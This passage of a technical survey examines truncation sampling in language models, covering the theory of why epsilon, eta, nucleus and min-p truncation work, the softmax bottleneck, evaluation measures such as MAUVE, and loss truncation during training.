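Finlayson and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the noise. They suppose that in a given context the model's log-probability for any token is at most d below the true one. The model may overestimate as much as it likes. Their theorem is that it then cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−d). The proof takes four steps:

1. The assumption means that Q(y) ≥ exp(−d) · P(y) for every token y.
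2. P and Q both sum to one, so any extra probability on a token x must come from the other tokens. Hence Q(x) − P(x) equals the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over all y other than x.
3. By step 1, each P(y) − Q(y) is at most (1 − exp(−d)) · P(y).
4. Adding these up gives at most (1 − exp(−d)) · (1 − P(x)), which is no more than 1 − exp(−d).

If nobody would write token x, then P(x) = 0 and Q(x) is at most 1 − exp(−d). A decoder that keeps only tokens whose probability under Q exceeds this bound will therefore never choose a token outside the support of P. Finlayson and colleagues offer this as the reason truncation works.

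The theorem is correct, but the thresholds that it justifies are far higher than the ones people use.

| Largest underestimation d | Smallest share of its true probability that any token gets | Threshold needed | Most tokens that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 99.91% | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.095 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

The guarantee holds for an epsilon of 0.0009 only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If the model gives even one rare surname half its true probability, the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.5, and the decoder can keep at most one token. No real model is accurate to within 0.1% on every rare word, so the theorem does not explain why a threshold of 0.0009 works.

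The threshold is so high because the proof covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to one token. When d is 0.1, up to 9.5% of the probability can be misplaced. If that 9.5% were split equally among 50,000 tokens, each would get 0.000002, and a very low threshold would remove them all.

The evenness of the noise is also the only real difference between the two papers' assumptions. If Q(y) ≥ exp(−d) · P(y) for every token, then Q is a mixture of P, with weight λ = exp(−d), and the probability distribution (Q − λP)/(1 − λ). So every model that satisfies the condition of Finlayson and colleagues is a mixture of human text and some kind of noise, and every such mixture satisfies their condition with d = −ln λ. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that the noise is nearly uniform. For λ = 0.8, this lowers the necessary threshold by a factor equal to the size of the vocabulary,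 from 0.2 to 0.000004.

The values of ε with the highest MAUVE scores lie between these extremes. They ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0009, roughly 75 to 225 times the limit for uniform noise. Either the noise is much less uniform than in the assumed mixture, or these thresholds remove many tokens that people do use. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the best threshold for a task may not be the one that recovers the support exactly.

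### The softmax bottleneck

A threshold can't remove a bad token that has a higher probability than a good one without also removing the good one. Finlayson and colleagues tried to get around this by exploiting a known source of error in a language model's last layer.

That layer turns the hidden state, a list of numbers, into logits. Each token has a fixed output vector of the same length as the hidden state. To get the token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers in its hidden state and 50,257 logits to set, so it cannot set them independently. For example, two tokens with similar output vectors get similar logits in every context.

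This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described it using a matrix of log-probabilities, with a row for every token and a column for every context. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. For GPT-2 XL, the rank can be at most 1,601. If the true matrix for human language has a higher rank, no choice of hidden states can reproduce it, so the model must get some probabilities wrong.

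The 2017 paper assumes that every token has a true probability above zero in every context, to allow for errors and for the flexibility of language. If so, the support is the whole vocabulary, and a decoder that recovered it would cut nothing. The theorem on overestimation still gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the gap between Q(x) and P(x), so a token whose model probability exceeds the threshold by 0.01 has a true probability of at least 0.01. A natural substitute for Hewitt's cost would count tokens with a negligible true probability as outside the support.

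### Basis-aware sampling

Finlayson and colleagues suppose that training has found the hidden state that minimizes the log loss for some context. The average of the tokens' output vectors is then the same whether they are weighted by the model's probabilities or by the true ones, because otherwise a small change in the hidden state would lower the loss. We can therefore learn some facts about P from the model's output even where its individual probabilities are wrong.

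To decide whether to keep a token, the decoder searches for a distribution that gives the token zero probability, has the right average output vector, and gives no token more than exp(d) times its model probability. If no such distribution exists, the token's true probability must be above zero, and the decoder keeps it. Otherwise, it rejects the token and draws again. The search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

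Their toy example has three tokens, a, b and c, and a hidden state of a single number, so each output vector is also a single number: 0.55 for a, 0.71 for b and 0.29 for c. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so the average output value, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.585. Suppose no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's.

- Token a could have a true probability of zero. Putting 0.70 on b and 0.30 on c gives the same average and stays within the limits, so the decoder rejects a.
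- Token b could not. Without it the average would be at most 0.55.
- Token c could not either. Without it, a would need a probability of 0.78 to produce the right average, but its limit is 0.63.

The decoder keeps b and c and rejects a, although a is nearly twice as likely as c under the model. An ordinary threshold of 0.47, based on the same factor of 1.9, would keep only b.

For a document that begins with "Taylor", GPT-2 XL assigns "Swift" a probability of 43% and the fragment "Sw" 0.22%, probably because the output vector for "Sw" resembles that of "Swift". Basis-aware sampling rejects "Sw" and keeps the surnames "Hanson" and "Hicks", which are less likely than "Sw". But it also rejects "Lee" and "Martin" and keeps the fragment "Kits", which has about the same probability. A rejection means only that the method could not establish that the token belongs to the support.

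The full calculation took more than a minute per token on the one commercial solver that could handle it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore kept only about 20 of the 700 to 1,200 equations, which reduced the time to about a tenth of a second per token. On GPT-2, they combined the method with eta-sampling and compared it with eta-sampling alone, at settings that rejected the same share of human text.

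At the settings that scored best on MAUVE, neither method won consistently across model sizes. At stricter settings, closer to greedy decoding, the basis-aware version scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher out of 100 on all four sizes. Adding more of the equations back raised the score further, which is evidence that the equations caused the gain. Human raters preferred the basis-aware version only slightly, by 43% to 38% at a permissive setting and by 48% to 47% at a strict one. The method did significantly worse than the other versions when combined with nucleus sampling.

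Later work casts doubt on the bottleneck as the main source of the tail. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. For about 84,000 contexts, Izzo counted which tokens had followed each one in the data and compared these frequencies with the models' predictions. Izzo then asked how closely a model with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers could match the frequencies if its hidden states and output vectors could take any values. The match was far closer than even the largest trained models achieved, so the trained models smoothed more than the bottleneck required.

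The comparison somewhat favors the free model, which had to fit only 84,000 contexts, whereas training involves about 300 billion predictions. Some of the contexts also occurred only once or twice, and a good model should not copy the frequencies there. Even so, the result counts against basis-aware sampling, which relies on the hidden state being the best possible one for each context.

Two mathematical results also suggest that the bottleneck does little harm to the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even randomly chosen output vectors allow a model to give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the single most likely token its correct probability,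 whatever the size of the vocabulary. It argues that the harder problem is finding such a solution through training. Neither result rules out that the bottleneck distorts the tail, which truncation removes.

### How much of the tail is noise?

Hewitt and colleagues assumed their mixture and did not measure it, but a later study of human text allows a rough check. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Falcon2-11B, over fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. At each position they checked whether a truncation rule would have cut the token that the human writer chose. The share of human-chosen tokens that the rule would have cut estimates the true probability lost, which is the first part of Hewitt's cost.

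| Rule | Human tokens cut | Model probability removed | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% | 86 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% | 211 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 6% | 44 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% | 91 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 5% | 89 |

Epsilon-sampling with ε = 0.0009 kept about half as many tokens as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, yet excluded less human text. This supports the complaint that nucleus sampling cuts the wrong tokens. One would also expect this result from any reasonably accurate model, because a fixed threshold keeps the most probability for a given average number of tokens.

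The match between the second and third columns counts against the mixture explanation. If the noise were nearly uniform, almost all of it would fall on tokens below the threshold. Truncation would then remove more of the model's probability than of human text, by roughly the noise weight, 1 − λ. At ε = 0.0003 there is no visible difference. Rounding in the published figures could hide a noise weight of about 0.3%, and variation between models and texts might hide somewhat more, but they could not hide an average of 20%.

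Noise with a weight of 0.3% could still do damage, because 45% of 200-token passages would contain at least one token drawn from it. But another explanation fits the figures as well. The tail may have about the right total probability but too little of it on rare words that suit the context and too much on words that don't. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that agreement on average does not rule out errors by the model. Under this explanation, the extra probability on absurd tokens comes from the rare good ones, whereas in the mixture every token in the support loses the same fraction of its probability.

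### Models underestimate rare sequences

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured such errors directly in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. The true probabilities of English sentences are unknown, so they built an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 Medium model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as the language to learn. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities for 500,000 other sequences with the true ones.

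The new models underestimated the probability of most sequences, especially the rarer ones. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error, but the error levelled off well above zero. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models overestimated the probability of the heavily edited sequences, but not that of the most common sequences.

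This supports the general idea of the smoothing account, even though smoothing is supposed to raise the probability of unlikely things. The underestimated sequences were rare but well formed, and the probability they lost went to sequences that were mostly ill formed, as would happen if a model spread some of its probability too evenly. The fact that the models underestimated sequences on average is not evidence for or against the account, because the average log error on samples from the true distribution equals minus the KL divergence and is therefore negative for every imperfect model.

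The finding does count against the mixture in its literal form. Suppose λ is 0.99 and 50,000 tokens share the noise equally. A token with a true probability of 0.5 gets 0.495, or 1% too little. A token with a true probability of one in ten million gets about three in ten million, because the noise adds more probability than scaling by λ removes. The mixture thus slightly underestimates common tokens and overestimates the rarest ones, whereas LeBrun and colleagues found that underestimation grew with rarity.

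Length accounts for part of the discrepancy. The experiment measured whole sequences, and long sequences tend to be rare. Losing 1% per token leaves a 100-token sequence with 37% of its true probability. But the error grew faster with length than it would if the error per token were constant, so length doesn't explain all of it. A model that takes the probability for absurd tokens mainly from rare, legitimate ones would be consistent with both this experiment and the figures on human text. The theorem on overestimation would not be useful for such a model, because d would be large.

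One of the new models in the experiment was another GPT-2 Medium, the same architecture as the model that defined the language. It could in principle have reproduced every probability exactly, so its errors must have come from limited data and imperfect training, not the softmax bottleneck. But the artificial language came from a softmax and gave every sequence some probability, so the experiment could not test whether truncation recovers a true support.

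Evidence is mixed on the "most tenuous assumption", that models smooth less in flat distributions. LeBrun and colleagues changed the temperature of their artificial language and found that models learned the higher-entropy versions more accurately, which favours the assumption. Izzo found the opposite among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times in Pythia's training data. The 12-billion-parameter model's predictions were further from the observed frequencies when a context's continuations were more varied, with a correlation of 0.81. For example, a line of code that declares a private string variable appeared 14,151 times, but the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the actual continuations was 0.79, and the model's distribution was flatter than the actual one.

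LeBrun and colleagues scored whole sequences in languages with different overall entropy, while Izzo scored single predictions within one body of text and found the problem less severe in longer contexts. Neither study separately measured how much probability goes to nonsense, which is the quantity needed to judge eta-sampling. If flat distributions give more probability to nonsense than peaked ones do, eta-sampling lowers its threshold in the contexts where a higher one would be safer.

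## What truncation improves, what it worsens, and whether current models need it

Truncation stops a model from writing some of what people write and makes everything else more likely. Whether this brings its output closer to human text depends on how the two effects are weighted in the measure used.

### Precision and recall

In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues describe truncation as giving up recall for precision. A sampler has high recall if it can produce most of the text that people write, and high precision if most of its text is something a person might write. They measure recall by forward cross-entropy, the sampler's average log loss on human text, and precision by reverse cross-entropy, which scores the sampler's text with human probabilities.

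They applied temperature, top-k, nucleus, eta- and locally typical sampling to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a similar open model. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose log loss is closest to the distribution's average. They used GPT-J, an open model about 50 times the size of the smallest of them, in place of the human distribution. They added a tiny amount to every token's probability to keep the forward measure finite. As expected, stronger truncation worsened the forward cross-entropy and improved the reverse one.

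Precision alone is a poor goal, though. A sampler that always picks GPT-J's most likely token has the best possible reverse cross-entropy, but it would probably get stuck in the same loops as greedy decoding.

Total variation distance counts both kinds of error. As truncation got stronger, the distance from GPT-J rose steadily, but the distance from the actual next token in human text generally fell, and Meister and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. The fall may come from how the distance is calculated. If the reference gives all its probability to the one observed token, the distance is 1 minus the sampler's probability for that token. Suppose people choose a, b and c with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model has these exactly right. Its average distance is 0.54. Cutting c lowers this to 0.50, and always choosing a lowers it to 0.40. Truncation can therefore lower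 the distance even when the model is perfect, so the fall is not evidence that truncation helped. The rise against GPT-J is only weak evidence of harm, because GPT-J also has a softmax tail and gives some probability to nonsense.

### MAUVE

MAUVE, the score Hewitt and colleagues used to compare truncation rules, combines both errors into one number for whole texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, avoid infinite values by comparing the human distribution P and the sampler's distribution Q with mixtures of the two:

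R = λ · P + (1 − λ) · Q, with λ between 0 and 1

KL(P‖R) measures how much human text the sampler misses, and KL(Q‖R) measures how much it writes that people would not. Both are finite because R gives some probability to everything that P or Q can produce. As λ varies, the points with coordinates exp(−5 · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5 · KL(P‖R)) form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if P and Q are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. Unlike log loss, MAUVE treats putting 1% of the probability on nonsense and dropping 1% of legitimate text as equally bad.

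Nobody can calculate these sums over all possible texts, so researchers collect a few thousand human and generated texts and use GPT-2 Large to turn each into a list of numbers. They then group similar lists into 500 clusters and compare how the two kinds of text are spread over the clusters. A sampler can lose many individual texts without lowering its score, provided it still produces enough similar ones, so MAUVE understates the main drawback of truncation.

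For GPT-2 XL on web text, the scores were as follows. The human score comes from people's choices between pairs of continuations.

| Decoding rule | MAUVE | Smoothed perplexity | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.02 | 497 | – |
| Plain sampling | 0.88 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 13.7 | 15.7 |

Nucleus sampling scores worse than plain sampling on perplexity, which measures recall, but better on MAUVE and in human judgments. It raises MAUVE about as much as replacing GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 XL does when both use nucleus sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking of how human-like the text was, though eight is a small sample and all the models were versions of GPT-2.

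Pillutla and colleagues also built a sampler to exploit another common measure, which compares the perplexity of generated text with that of human text. The sampler picks the first 15% of a passage's tokens at random, then chooses the rest so that the passage's overall perplexity matches that of human text. The two perplexities were almost equal, but the generated text had a MAUVE score of 0.06.

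Meister and colleagues compared their token-level measures with MAUVE and found that moderate truncation gave the best scores. Reverse cross-entropy against GPT-J had almost no correlation with MAUVE (between −0.11 and 0.08), while reverse KL divergence correlated strongly (between −0.73 and −0.80, negative because lower divergence is better). The two measures differ only in that reverse KL subtracts the sampler's entropy, so more variety lowers it, and more precise text scored well only if it also stayed varied.

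### Text that fools people but not classifiers

MAUVE compares broad groups of texts, so it can miss small statistical differences that distinguish generated text from human text. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, drew about 250,000 passages from GPT-2 Large with each of three decoding rules. For each rule, they trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to tell these passages from human ones. A simpler classifier used only how often each token occurred. University students discussed ten examples as a group, then did the same task with 50 passages per rule. The figures are for passages of 192 tokens that started with one token of human text, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

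| Decoding rule | BERT classifier | Token counts only | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Plain sampling | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for students to detect but the easiest for classifiers. It contains few absurd words that a reader would notice, but it overuses common words, which a classifier can learn from word counts. By the formula for an ideal judge, an accuracy of 88% means the total variation distance between top-k text and human text is at least 0.76.

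The paper's title does not fit nucleus sampling. The students detected nucleus text about as easily as plain samples, since a difference of six points means little with so few passages. This seems to conflict with the preference for nucleus text in the study by Pillutla and colleagues and with nucleus sampling's high HUSE score, but people may prefer one passage to another and still recognise both as generated. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that p would have to be much lower than 0.92 to fool readers significantly more often than plain sampling does, but a lower p would also introduce the statistical oddities of top-k text.

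Top-k sampling uses more common words than people do, while plain sampling uses more rare ones. A classifier trained to detect top-k text was right only 44% of the time on plain samples, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned to treat common words as a sign of machine text. The classifier trained on nucleus text was right about 80% of the time on nucleus, top-k and plain samples alike.

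### Truncating each step and truncating whole texts

Cutting tokens is only half of what a truncation rule does. It also rescales the remaining probabilities, and it does this separately at each step. An alternative is to discard every text that contains a cut token and rescale all the surviving texts together. Researchers call these local and global normalisation:

local probability of a text = Q(text) / (S₁ · S₂ · … · S_T)

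global probability of a text = Q(text) / Z

Here S₁ is the share of probability that the rule keeps at the first step of that text, S₂ the share at the second, and so on. Z is the total probability of all surviving texts. Global normalisation preserves the surviving texts' relative probabilities because Z is the same for every text, whereas local normalisation changes them because the product of kept shares differs between texts.

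Suppose a model generates two-token texts using top-k sampling with k = 2. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.3, and top-k sampling removes the other tokens, which have a total probability of 0.1. After *a*, the probability is spread over many tokens, so the two most likely, *x* and *y*, have probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.1. After *b*, *x* has probability 0.5 and *y* has 0.4.

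| Text | Model's probability | Product of kept shares | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a x | 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.444 | 0.267 |
| a y | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.222 | 0.133 |
| b x | 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.185 | 0.333 |
| b y | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.148 | 0.267 |

Of the texts that survive truncation, "b x" is the most probable under the original model. Local normalisation makes "a x" more than twice as likely as "b x", because the rule removes 70% of the probability after "a" and redistributes all of it to "x" and "y".

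The right version depends on why the model gave the cut tokens their probability. If they were legitimate continuations of a, then "a x" is no more common in human text than the model estimated, and global normalisation gives the right proportions. If they were noise, as in the mixture Hewitt and colleagues proposed, their probability should have gone to x and y, and rescaling at each step moves it there.

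Nucleus sampling limits the distortion because the tokens kept at each step hold at least p of the probability. With p = 0.95, the product of these shares over a 200-token text lies between 1/28,500 and 1. Top-k sampling has no comparable limit, since the top 40 tokens may hold very little of the probability when the distribution is flat. In *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (2025), Kempton and Burrell also found that nucleus sampling had the smallest distortion. *TempTest* (2025) presents a detector that uses the trace this distortion leaves in text and works without information about which model wrote it.

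Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compared the two versions on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Nobody can calculate Z for real texts, so they used an approximate method:

1. Generate a text with ordinary, local truncation.
2. Generate a second text in the same way.
3. Divide the second text's product of kept shares by the first's. Switch to the second text with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.
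4. Repeat the comparison 500 times with new texts, and keep the last text chosen.

In the two-token example, the procedure always moves from "a x" to "b x" when it draws the latter, but makes the reverse move only a third of the time. Over many rounds, this undoes the local distortion. Each text began without a prompt and ran to at most 512 tokens. These are the MAUVE scores for the largest model:

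| Setting | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.587 | 0.534 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.431 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 |

Without truncation the two versions are identical, so the difference of 0.053 in the first row is noise. The other differences are mostly much larger and favour local normalisation. Gareev and colleagues give three reasons. First, global normalisation produces shorter texts, because each further step can only lower the total probability, with no rescaling to compensate. Second, it favours texts to which the model already assigns a very high probability, and these are often poor. Third, it makes repetitive loops more likely relative to ordinary text. In a loop the next token is almost certain, so truncation removes none of the probability, whereas an ordinary 200-token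 text might keep 96% at each step. In that case, local normalisation makes the ordinary text about 3,500 times more likely relative to the loop than global normalisation does.

Both versions remove the same tokens in every context, yet at p = 0.9 one scores 0.507 and the other 0.110. Some of the benefit of ordinary truncation must therefore come from the rescaling rather than from removing the tail. The rescaling favours texts that pass through contexts with many options.

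However, the comparison uses the same k or p for both versions, and global normalisation gives less varied text at the same setting. Kempton and Burrell compared them at equal diversity and found global normalisation better. Even in the scores above, global truncation with k = 10,000 beats local truncation with k = 100. Local normalisation makes strict settings much less harmful, but it is not better in general.

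The first column also shows no benefit from truncation. On the other three Pythia models, the best local settings scored at most 0.06 higher than no truncation, with margins of error of around 0.1. Pillutla and colleagues found a clear gain on GPT-2, but they used a different method. They gave the model a prompt and scored 5,000 texts per setting, while Gareev and colleagues used no prompt and scored 200.

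### Min-p sampling and the dispute over it

Newer rules are designed to choose better which tokens to keep. Min-p sampling, which Minh Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.06 if the top token has a probability of 0.6, and 0.001 if it has a probability of 0.01. Like eta-sampling, min-p keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat. When one token dominates, it behaves like nucleus sampling; after "My name", for example, even a fraction of 0.05 cuts "'s".

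Min-p sampling was promoted mainly for use at high temperatures. At temperature 2, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities becomes its square root, so a min-p threshold of 0.1 keeps the tokens whose original probability was at least 1% of the top token's. A nucleus can grow to tens of thousands of tokens at this temperature, as it did in the science-fiction story generated by Llama-3.1-8B.

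The min-p paper, the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, reported that human raters consistently scored min-p above nucleus sampling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, obtained the data and found that the paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. It had also pooled all conditions into a single test, including one in which nucleus sampling used p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

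They reanalysed the ratings from the more permissive settings, where 53 people had scored quality and diversity at temperatures 1, 2 and 3. They ran 12 tests comparing min-p with either plain or nucleus sampling. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level, but after a correction for multiple tests, it was significantly better only in quality at temperature 3, compared with plain sampling.

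These results contradict the claim that min-p is "consistently" better, but they don't show that the rules are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and we would expect fewer than one significant result in 12 by chance alone. The tests are not independent because they share raters, but a small average advantage fits the data better than no advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with longer stories and more reasonable settings for nucleus sampling. Min-p again did better in some conditions at temperatures 2 and 3, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that all the rules, including min-p, scored lower there than at lower temperatures. A user who wants the best text would avoid those conditions, so min-p's advantage there may not be useful.

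Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used models of up to 9 billion parameters, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. Trying more settings gives a rule more chances of a high score, so they compared the best result from equal numbers of randomly chosen settings. Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a problem with the prompt format, min-p did better than the other rules on two of 12 models in a second run. In a separate evaluation with a language model as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling and ten times as many as for plain sampling.

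### Truncation on newer models

Min-p is available in widely used software for running open models, including Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. Even newer rules are designed to make truncation less sensitive to temperature. Top-nσ sampling, for example, sets its threshold from the highest logit and the standard deviation of all the logits. Temperature scales both by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

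The differences between truncation rules remain small. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered each question eight times. Its most frequent answer was scored for mathematics and exam questions, while a programming question counted as solved if at least one of the eight programs was correct.

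| Sampling | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 31.6% | 33.5% | 16.2% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 41.3% | 48.2% | 17.8% |
| Nucleus with top-k | 38.7% | 45.7% | 17.4% |
| Min-p | 39.0% | 46.3% | 17.3% |
| Epsilon-sampling | 40.9% | 47.6% | 17.2% |

Plain sampling at temperature 1 was clearly worse than every other method on the first two tasks, so this model needed some correction. But lowering the temperature worked at least as well as truncation, even though it leaves every token with a nonzero probability. These tasks have right answers, so variety matters less than it does in fiction.

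Truncation may also have less effect in newer models. Li and colleagues note that post-training, the further training that turns a next-token predictor into an assistant, often sharpens the distribution so much that only a few tokens remain after truncation at each step.

For open-ended writing, too much sharpness can become the bigger problem. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, compared human text from Wikipedia with text by Qwen3-8B under common truncation rules. The model's text used its top two tokens at each step far more often, while people more often chose tokens ranked third to twelfth or lower. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 raises the probability of a kept token by at most 11%, so it alone cannot explain a large excess. The rest must come from the model's own distribution or from the predictable contexts that its text creates, and cutting the tail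 fixes neither.

Ding and colleagues therefore adjust the logits before any truncation. They lower the scores of tokens that are likely in any context and of tokens the model has used recently. This shifted the model's choices from the two top-ranked tokens towards those ranked third to twelfth, closer to the human pattern.

None of these comparisons includes a leading commercial model, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still need truncation. These models probably put much less probability in the tail than GPT-2 did, but they also write much longer outputs. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning would need a tail of 0.002% per step to be as likely to avoid the tail as a 200-token passage with a tail of 0.1% per step. A model that corrects its own mistakes could tolerate a larger tail.

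## Loss truncation: ignoring the examples the model finds least likely

Truncation rules correct a model's distribution at each step of generation but leave its training unchanged. Kang and Hashimoto proposed changing the training instead, with a method called loss truncation. It skips the training examples with the highest log loss, because many of these are examples a model should not imitate.

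### Invalid examples in the training data

Hewitt and colleagues attribute the tail to hedging against legitimate surprises, whereas Kang and Hashimoto attribute it to bad data. They studied Gigaword, a collection of news articles used to train models to write a headline from the start of an article. One article begins by reporting that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system. Its real headline adds that the release is on Thursday, which can't be inferred from the text the model is given. Training can lower the log loss on such headlines only by making the model assign more probability to days of the week, and a model that learns to do this will also add unsupported days to headlines for other articles.

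Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the model's input. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a log loss above 40 contained such facts.

They illustrate the harm with the same kind of toy problem as Ji and colleagues, fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. The large hump, centred on 0, is valid data, and the small one to its right is noise. Minimising log loss places the peak of the curve at about 3, in the gap between the humps. Truncating the model's output afterwards wouldn't help, because truncation keeps the values with the highest probability, and here even the most likely value is a bad one. Dropping a fifth of the data before fitting puts the curve almost exactly where minimising total variation distance would.

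### The bound on total variation distance

Total variation distance is robust to bad data, because a small share of invalid examples can change it by at most that share. But it is difficult to minimise directly, so Kang and Hashimoto looked for an upper bound on it that is as easy to minimise as log loss.

The usual limit is Pinsker's inequality, which says that the squared distance is at most half the KL divergence. It is useless if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, since the KL divergence is then infinite. Their version first removes a fraction c of the data. Let P be the distribution of all the data, P_t the distribution of what remains, and Q the model's distribution. Then

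TV(Q, P)² ≤ ½ · KL(P_t‖Q) + 2c + c²

The proof is short:

1. P is a mixture of P_t, with weight 1 − c, and the removed data, with weight c. The distance between P_t and P is therefore at most c.
2. The distance from Q to P is at most the distance from Q to P_t plus the distance from P_t to P, so TV(Q, P) ≤ TV(Q, P_t) + c.
3. Squaring the right-hand side gives TV(Q, P_t)² + 2c · TV(Q, P_t) + c². Pinsker's inequality limits the first term to ½ · KL(P_t‖Q), and the second is at most 2c because a total variation distance never exceeds 1.

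Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. The true distance is 0.1, but the upper bound from Pinsker's inequality is infinite. If truncation removes exactly that 10% (c = 0.1), KL(P_t‖Q) is zero and the new bound is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46.

The gap between 0.1 and 0.46 comes entirely from the last step, which replaces a distance of zero with 1. Applying Pinsker's inequality at the second step instead gives the bound TV(Q, P) ≤ √(½ · KL(P_t‖Q)) + c, which equals 0.1 in this example.

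The bound holds whichever examples are removed, but trying every possible subset is infeasible. The KL divergence equals the log loss on the remaining data minus the entropy of that data. Kang and Hashimoto ignore the entropy, which can only loosen the bound, and lower the log loss by dropping the examples where it is highest. The resulting bound is a reason to expect the method to help, but it is too loose to give a numerical guarantee. The squared distance cannot exceed 1, while half the log loss of an ordinary headline is about 10. The term 2c + c² alone exceeds 1 once c is above 0.41, and c was 0.6 in the main experiment.

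### The training procedure

Training has two stages. In the first, called hot-starting, the model trains on all the data with ordinary log loss. In the second, the program repeats three steps for each small batch of examples:

1. Compute the log loss of each example.
2. Compare it with a cutoff, the value that a fraction c of recent losses exceed. The program estimates the cutoff from the last 10,000 examples and updates it every 10,000.
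3. Set the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so that it has no effect on the update.

Hot-starting is necessary because an untrained model's losses don't indicate which examples are invalid. It also lets the model learn from examples that are later skipped, since a headline with an invented fact can still be good English.

Loss truncation removes whole examples from the training data, not tokens from the next-token distribution, so the trained model still has a softmax tail that a decoder can cut off. Kang and Hashimoto also tried this with nucleus sampling, and the loss-truncated model's headlines overlapped more with the real ones at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.9.

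### Results on headlines

Kang and Hashimoto trained two copies of a small recurrent network to write headlines on Gigaword, for 200,000 steps each. One used log loss throughout, and the other switched to loss truncation halfway. They scored the headlines for quality, for diversity, and with HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Higher is better for all three.

| Training | Decoding | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
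|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation | Plain sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Log loss | Top-k, k = 100 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Log loss | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Log loss | Beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
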